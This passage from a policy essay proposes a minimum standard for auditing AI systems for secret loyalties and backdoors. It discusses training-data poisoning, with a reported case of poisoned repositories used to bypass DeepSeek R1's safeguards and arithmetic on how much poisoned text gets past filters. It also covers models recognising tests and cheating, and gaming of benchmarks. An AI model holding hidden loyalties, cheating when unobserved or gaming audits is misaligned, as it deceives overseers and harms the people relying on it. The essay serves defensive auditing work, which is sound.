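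Desai, who favours standards, warns that expensive assessments could exclude smaller developers. Setting deadlines before standards are ready is also risky. The EU had to postpone its duties for high-risk AI systems because the supporting standards were late.

These are good reasons not to require a particular tool and not to treat a pass as proof, but they are much weaker reasons to have no standard. Without one, companies and their auditors choose the test, its scope and what to publish, as they can under the White House accord. Customers may then be just as overconfident as they would be with a standard, and have less information to correct them. A rule requiring auditors to report how often their method finds known faults would reveal a 5% detection rate that a certificate alone would not show. The rule would also stay useful as methods improved.

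Lawmakers can also plan for methods to go out of date. The Great American AI Act would revoke auditors' licences if their methods became obsolete. The international network started cautiously with automated tests of ability, where practice is fairly mature. That approach produces sound guidance, but the guidance on secret loyalties will come last if each document has to wait until the science is settled.

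To limit gaming, tests need to change and include questions that developers have not seen. After the Volkswagen scandal, the EU kept its limits on diesel emissions and added road tests. The network recommends keeping benchmark questions or answers private to reduce the risk that models have trained on them. Canada's AI safety institute, whose paper UK AISI summarises, wants evaluators to be as open as possible about their aims and methods while withholding dangerous details and data that would spoil a test. Under the American framework, both the questions and the methods are secret, which may make the test harder to game but leaves outsiders unable to tell whether it is any good.

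## What a minimum testing standard would contain

A standard can set what every audit must include and let the auditor choose the tools. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent checks of AI systems, interviewed people who test such systems for a living. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* calls for "floors, not ceilings", meaning a minimum for every evaluation, with room for deeper testing where a particular use demands it.

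A minimum standard for testing AI systems for hidden corruption and flawed principles could have ten items. Experiments support some, others come from fields such as accounting and computer security, and a few rest on judgement because nobody has tested whether they work.

### Principles, fingerprints and records

The developer should publish the system's principles with a date and version number, and keep old versions available. Otherwise an auditor cannot know which text to test against, and a customer cannot see what has changed. Experiments show that auditors can find contradictions in such principles and measure how closely a model follows them. Nobody has shown that publication leads companies to write better principles.

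A company that builds a product on somebody else's model should publish its own instructions too. CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance* reports that the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an American digital rights group, objected to a NIST draft on documentation. CDT said the draft left out how datasets and models work together in a full system, including its user interface and parts from other companies. This matters because a problem can come from the prompt rather than the model, as Grok's remarks about South Africa did.

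The standard should also require proof that the tested model is the one customers use. Banerjee and Aarne propose periodically comparing a fingerprint of the deployed weights with that of the approved version, ideally through a hardware-enforced channel. They also want several people to authorise each release, and a log of who approved it and which tests preceded it. The system prompt needs a fingerprint too, because a malicious prompt could contain the password for a backdoor.

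Support for this item comes mainly from computer security, where fingerprint checks are routine. Another reason, specific to AI, is that different providers can serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns. A matching fingerprint proves only that two files are identical, so the file must also be audited.

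The experimental evidence is strongest for requiring records of training data, because only the teams with access to that data succeeded in the blind audit of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Lamerton and Roger call dataset monitoring a primary line of defence. The records should show where each part of the data came from, which model wrote any synthetic text, how the developer filtered or altered the data, and who approved each change.

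There is also a simple argument for recording who changed what. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* points out that an outside attacker has to interfere with the training process, for example by tampering with data or editing weights. Defenders control the places where this can happen and can guard them with access controls and code review. The argument is weaker when the attacker is an executive who already has access, so some researchers who study secret loyalties want the restrictions to cover executives too.

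Filters alone are not enough to keep poisoned text out of training data. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train R1, and that users could then bypass the model's safeguards. They also calculate that if an attack needs 250 documents to get through a filter that removes 99.9% of poisoned text, the attacker must plant about 250,000. In the training data of a very large model, that is still only about 0.0003% of the text.

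Developers can at least measure their filters by planting known bad samples and counting how many the filters catch. Keeping complete records is harder, and Banerjee and Aarne think saving the weights, data and random numbers from every training step would probably take too much storage. A realistic minimum would be a saved copy of the model from each main stage, though nobody has tested how many copies an investigator needs.

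### Tests for named beneficiaries

Before testing begins, the auditor should list the possible beneficiaries of a secret loyalty. For most products the list would include the developer, its executives and main investors, the vendor, any government with power over these companies, and firms that could profit from the system's advice. The list helps because, as *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* explains, a model loyal to someone must in some form distinguish that party from others and give its interests special weight. The auditor can then look for that pattern rather than for anything unusual.

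For each name, the auditor writes realistic situations in which that party stands to gain, then repeats them with a comparable name in its place. The experimental evidence is stronger for these matched controls than for the search, because in Lamerton and Roger's experiments, swapping names helped only when the auditor already knew the condition that activated the loyalty.

The international network advises evaluators to set the number of test items by power analysis, which calculates how many tests would probably reveal a difference of a given size. If p and q are the rates of loyal answers for two names, the auditor needs about this many answers for each:

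n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With 50 answers per politician, Lamerton and Roger could not clearly separate the true beneficiary's 18% from another politician's 8%. They would have needed about 170 answers per politician.

A longer list of names requires more answers per name. An auditor who compares 20 names with a control at the usual 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, even if the model treats all the names the same. Correcting for this raises the requirement to about 330 answers per name, or nearly 7,000 in total. If many of the questions are rewordings of one another, the auditor needs even more answers.

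Testers should file their plan before the first test, so that nobody can later drop the names or questions that gave awkward results. The network calls this preregistration and considers it best practice. AI testers adopted it from other sciences. The network also advises evaluators to keep the questions they use to refine a test separate from those that produce the final result.

### Looking inside, and checking for test recognition

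The standard should include white-box tests where a hidden fault could do serious or irreversible harm, though where to draw that line is a matter of judgement. The experimental evidence for these tests is mixed. Banerjee and Aarne write that white-box methods can often detect backdoors that black-box tests miss, but white-box tools helped little with the hardest models in AuditBench. Banerjee and Aarne recommend combining white-box tests with data audits and running the tests on saved copies of the model from every stage of training. An auditor who finds a strange internal signal can then check when it first appeared and what data the model had just been trained on.

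Every audit should check whether the model recognises that it is being tested. The network wants evaluators to report any remarks that indicate such recognition and discuss how it could affect the results. It also says that measuring unspoken recognition remains an open problem. The auditor can still run some tasks twice, once with a line announcing a test and once without. This check has some experimental support, since such a line sharply reduced cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 in one small experiment. If the two results differ a lot, the auditor has no good basis for a clean report without supporting evidence from real use.

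### Testing the auditor

Before anyone relies on an auditor, someone else should test the auditor on a set of models, some with planted faults and some without, and keep the answers secret. The auditor's report should state the share of planted faults found and the share of sound models wrongly flagged. Medical laboratories take similar tests, using samples whose contents the organisers know. AI researchers have also used models with planted faults to measure how well testing methods work.

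Small exercises give only rough figures. If an auditor finds 16 of 20 planted faults, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. By the rule of three, an auditor who wants to show a false-alarm rate below 5% must examine about 60 sound models without a false alarm. Few auditors could afford to build such a collection, so they would have to share one and replace its models regularly. The rates would apply only to faults like the planted ones, so the report should describe the faults that were planted.

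### Independence, consequences and retesting

An auditor should have no financial stake in the result and should be free to publish it, along with any requests the company refused. CDT (2025) asks auditors to disclose their methods, their assumptions and the version of the system they examined. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by Canada's AI safety institute on the industry department's website, adds conflicts of interest, the test's purpose and the statistical uncertainty to that list. It gives the example of a model answering 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so a rival with 87 correct answers is not clearly better.

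Scandals in accounting and other forms of auditing showed why auditors should be independent, but AI auditors cannot yet be fully so. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* notes that many assessors are small and could easily come to depend on the companies they assess. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the testing company Humane Intelligence, told Fathom that being a purely independent evaluator is "nearly impossible" for now. Nonfinancial ties also matter. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports attacks on some evaluators for their closeness to effective altruism, a movement long concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. Auditors should therefore disclose their affiliations as well as their income.

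The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a central body to accredit and fund evaluators. CFR's *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* raises questions any such body would face, including who finances it and whether a company can refuse it access.

The parties should also agree beforehand which results count as a failure, who decides and what happens next. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) quotes Bogen, who heads CDT's AI Governance Lab, as saying that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Bogen pointed to the limits of outside checks in finance and aviation. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) gives the example of New York City's compulsory audits of AI hiring tools, which appear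 to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much.

Preregistration is a good precedent for fixing thresholds early, but the thresholds themselves are a matter of judgement. A flag for corruption should normally lead to an investigation and temporary limits on the system, since most flags may be false alarms. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems (2026)* includes a chart of who is responsible for what at each stage of a system's life, which could help auditors identify whom to contact when they follow up on a flag.

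Finally, the standard would require repeating the tests after every change to the model, prompt or filters, and at regular intervals in case a change went unannounced. Fathom observes that a system that passed last month may behave differently today. Incidents such as the unauthorised edits to Grok's prompt support this requirement, but there are no experiments on how often to retest. A fixed set of checks might be enough after a small change, but a new model would need the whole audit.

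### What each kind of access allows

A customer with black-box access can carry out only some of the ten items. Open weights help the customer test the finished model, but usually don't help them trace its history.

| Item | Black-box access | Open weights | Full inside access | Main support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Published principles** | Tests against whatever the company publishes | The same | Also covers private rules and scoring instructions | Experiments for the tests; judgement for publication |
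| **Proof of the model in use** | No, only comparison of answers over time | Yes, if the customer runs the file | Yes | Borrowed from computer security |
| **Training and change records** | No | Rarely | Yes, if they are complete | Experiments |
| **Tests for named beneficiaries** | Yes | Yes | Yes, with better clues about whom to list | Experiments for the controls; weaker for detection |
| **White-box tests** | No | Yes | Yes, including saved copies | Mixed experiments; judgement on when to require them |
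| **Check for test recognition** | Partly, with announced and unannounced tests | Also internal activity | Also raw reasoning and records of real use | Experiments |
| **Calibration of the auditor** | For black-box methods | Also for white-box methods | Also for searches of training data | Experiments; practice in laboratories |
| **Independence and publication** | Partly, as terms of use may get in the way | Mostly | Only with a contract or a law | Borrowed from auditing |
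| **Thresholds and consequences** | Customer can set its own | Customer can set its own | Can also bind the developer | Borrowed from science; judgement on levels |
| **Retesting** | Yes, but changes may go unnoticed | Yes, and the file stays the same | Yes, with notice of every change | Incidents; judgement on frequency |

### A hospital chooses a triage assistant

Suppose a hospital wants an AI assistant that reads each emergency patient's notes and suggests how urgently a doctor should see the patient, from level 1 (immediately) to level 5. A small vendor has built it on another company's model and offers only black-box access. Rules for medical devices may cover the assistant's clinical accuracy, but the hospital has no guideline for finding a hidden loyalty or judging the assistant's principles.

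The hospital begins by deciding what counts as a serious error. Chowdhury says that clients need help defining what "good" means "a hundred percent of the time". The doctors define a serious error as the assistant placing a patient at level 4 or 5 who then needs intensive care within a day. They also decide to pause the purchase if a single such error occurs, until they understand it.

The hospital then runs the assistant on 3,000 past cases, drawn at random from its own records with identifying details removed. If the assistant makes no serious errors, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is 0.1%. At that rate, it would make 60 serious errors a year among the department's 60,000 annual patients.

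A background trial gives stronger evidence. For three months, the assistant receives the notes of every new patient, but the nurses make the decisions without seeing its suggestions. Because it works on real cases in their normal form, it has few cues that it is being tested. If it makes no serious errors with 15,000 patients, the bound falls to 0.02%, or 12 a year. The trial would still miss a backdoor set to activate at a later date.

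To look for favouritism, the hospital lists 20 organisations that could gain from the assistant's decisions, including the vendor, its investors, insurers, private clinics and makers of medical equipment. It runs 1,000 cases twice, changing only the patient's insurer. Suppose the level changes in 30 of them. If the insurer made no difference, about half of these changes should favour each company's patients. If 25 of the 30 favour the same company, a split this uneven would happen by chance only about once in 3,000 attempts, which is convincing even when 20 organisations are tested. The hospital should also run some cases twice without changing anything, to measure how much the answers vary between identical runs.

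The written principles need a separate check, because the assistant may perfectly follow a flawed rule. For example, the principles might tell it to lower the urgency of anyone who has visited the department more than five times in a year, on the theory that such patients are seldom in danger. The doctors can test this rule by picking out the frequent visitors in the replayed cases and comparing the urgency levels the assistant assigned with what happened to those patients. If the rule mainly delays people with severe chronic illness, the doctors can reject it even if they find no technical fault.

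The hospital cannot do the rest itself. Before signing, it should demand these things from the vendor:

- the name and version of the underlying model, the full system prompt, and a fingerprint of both;
- a list of who trained or changed the model, when, and with what data;
- a report from an outside auditor who had access to the weights and training records, with that auditor's detection and false-alarm rates;
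- notice before every update, and the right to keep the old version until the hospital has tested the new one;
- the right to publish its results and to switch the assistant off without a penalty.

A small vendor may be unable to supply the training records because the company behind the underlying model will not share them. The hospital can then choose another product or limit what this one may do, for example by letting the assistant raise a patient's urgency but never lower it. The assistant could still harm patients under that limit, because moving favoured patients up the queue makes everyone else wait longer.

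The wording of the hospital's report matters as much as the tests.

| The hospital may write | It may not write |
|---|---|
| This version made no serious errors with 15,000 of our patients. The 95% upper bound for similar patients is 0.02%. | The assistant is safe, here or at other hospitals. |
| We changed 20 listed names and found no measurable effect. Our tests would probably have missed effects smaller than the size given here. | The assistant has no secret loyalty. |
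| The rule on frequent visitors delayed these patients, and our doctors consider the delay unacceptable. | The assistant's principles are sound because it follows them. |
| The vendor did not show us the training records. | We found no sign of tampering with the training data. |

The last statement in the right-hand column would be literally true, but readers would assume that somebody had looked.

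### Objections to a minimum standard

The most obvious objection to a minimum standard is that a small developer may be unable to pay for a thorough outside audit. Bogen and colleagues at CDT warn of "regulatory moats", rules that protect large companies because only they can afford to comply. Banerjee and Aarne would apply their requirements only to the most advanced general-purpose models, to spare smaller developers unnecessary expense.

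That exemption makes sense for training models but less for using them, since a small vendor's triage assistant could affect patients in 50 hospitals. A better way to cut costs would be to avoid repeating work. The developer of the underlying model could pay for the inside audit once, and each vendor would then test only what it had added. Hospitals that buy the same product could also share the tests, as long as each checked the results on some of its own patients.

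Qualified auditors are scarce, so money is not the only constraint. The Frontier Model Forum says that few outside organisations can assess the most advanced models rigorously and securely. The European think tank interface suggested that the EU's code of practice make outside assessment the rule, and let a developer skip it only after searching for a qualified assessor for four weeks without success. New auditors would then know that there was demand for their services.

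Developers could train their models on any published test, so the standard should publish the requirements and keep most of the questions private. The Canadian institute thinks evaluators must withhold much of a test set to reduce this risk substantially, because developers can use the published part to generate similar questions for training. Comparing scores on the public and private parts shows whether a model has learned the test. However, anyone who tests through a vendor's service reveals the questions to that vendor, so the hospital should save some of its cases for the final decision and use new ones after every update.

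Critics also fear that a pass will reassure people too much. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that building evaluations that reliably measure what the assessors intend remains very hard. Fathom, by contrast, admires the UL mark, which shows someone buying a toaster that an independent body has tested it for safety.

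The experiments give the critics the stronger case on hidden corruption. Any such mark should therefore show the auditor's detection rate, and buyers should keep other precautions. Banerjee and Aarne recommend monitoring systems in use and restricting what they can do, on the assumption that any model might be corrupt. They also suggest buying from several developers, whose models could check one another's work.

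Finally, because an audit could expose secrets, the Canadian institute would divide the findings between three audiences. The public would get enough to understand the results, trusted bodies such as governments could see more sensitive material, and the developer would get the details it needs to fix the faults. For example, the public could learn that testers had bypassed a safeguard, while only the developer and certain government bodies learned how.

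A company could abuse such an arrangement by calling every embarrassing result sensitive. Some facts should therefore always be public: the auditor's level of access, the number of tests, the detection and false-alarm rates, and the kinds of information the company removed. None of these would help an attacker much. A developer could publish only a fingerprint of its training records, which an investigator who later obtained the records could use to check whether anyone had altered them since.

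### Where the proposals disagree

These groups agree that outsiders should test AI systems, but they disagree about who should have to take part. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* favours compulsory checks for catastrophic risks, such as cyberattacks or loss of control. For harm to individual people or property, it prefers a voluntary system that would give participating companies legal clarity, easier access to insurance and a competitive advantage. The triage assistant would probably fall under the voluntary system. CDT is concerned that proposals centred on catastrophe may miss damage to civil rights and liberties, and a rule that delays certain patients is closer to that kind of harm.

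A voluntary system is also poorly suited to finding deliberate corruption. An honest company might volunteer to show that its product is sound, but one that had planted a hidden loyalty in its AI system would either decline to take part or look for an auditor who was unlikely to find it.

Who chooses and pays the auditor matters. Fathom wants the builder, the tester and the body that sets the standard to be separate, with licensed auditors competing for work. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically select and pay these auditors, who might then lower their standards to win business. The FRONTIER Act, the bill that followed the Great American AI Act draft in July 2026, has the same weakness. LawAI would require developers to carry liability insurance, so that insurers risk their own money if they misjudge a system.

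Insurance could work well for visible accidents, such as a patient who dies in the waiting room. It would do less about a hidden loyalty that makes thousands of hospitals pay slightly too much, because customers who never notice a loss do not make claims. Licensing can require auditors to look for such a loyalty but gives them little to lose if they fail. A public fund that assigned auditors to companies would avoid the conflict of interest, though it would still need funding.

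The proposals also differ in what they would standardise. Fathom wants government to define what counts as safe enough, and criticises OpenAI's proposal for having CAISI set only the audit method. The Canadian institute concentrates on how evaluators report their work and warns that overly rigid rules encourage companies to game them. CDT wants evaluators to match the scope of each assessment to its goals, without letting narrow questions crowd out broader inquiry. The researchers who study secret loyalties put more weight on access to the training process and better detection methods.

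Their concern exposes a weakness in a standard that covers only reporting. An auditor could follow all of the Canadian institute's advice, describing a test's purpose, method, uncertainty and conflicts of interest, even if the test had almost no chance of finding a secret loyalty. Requirements for access and calibration would fill that gap. They are also the most expensive items on the list and the ones that most depend on the developer's cooperation.
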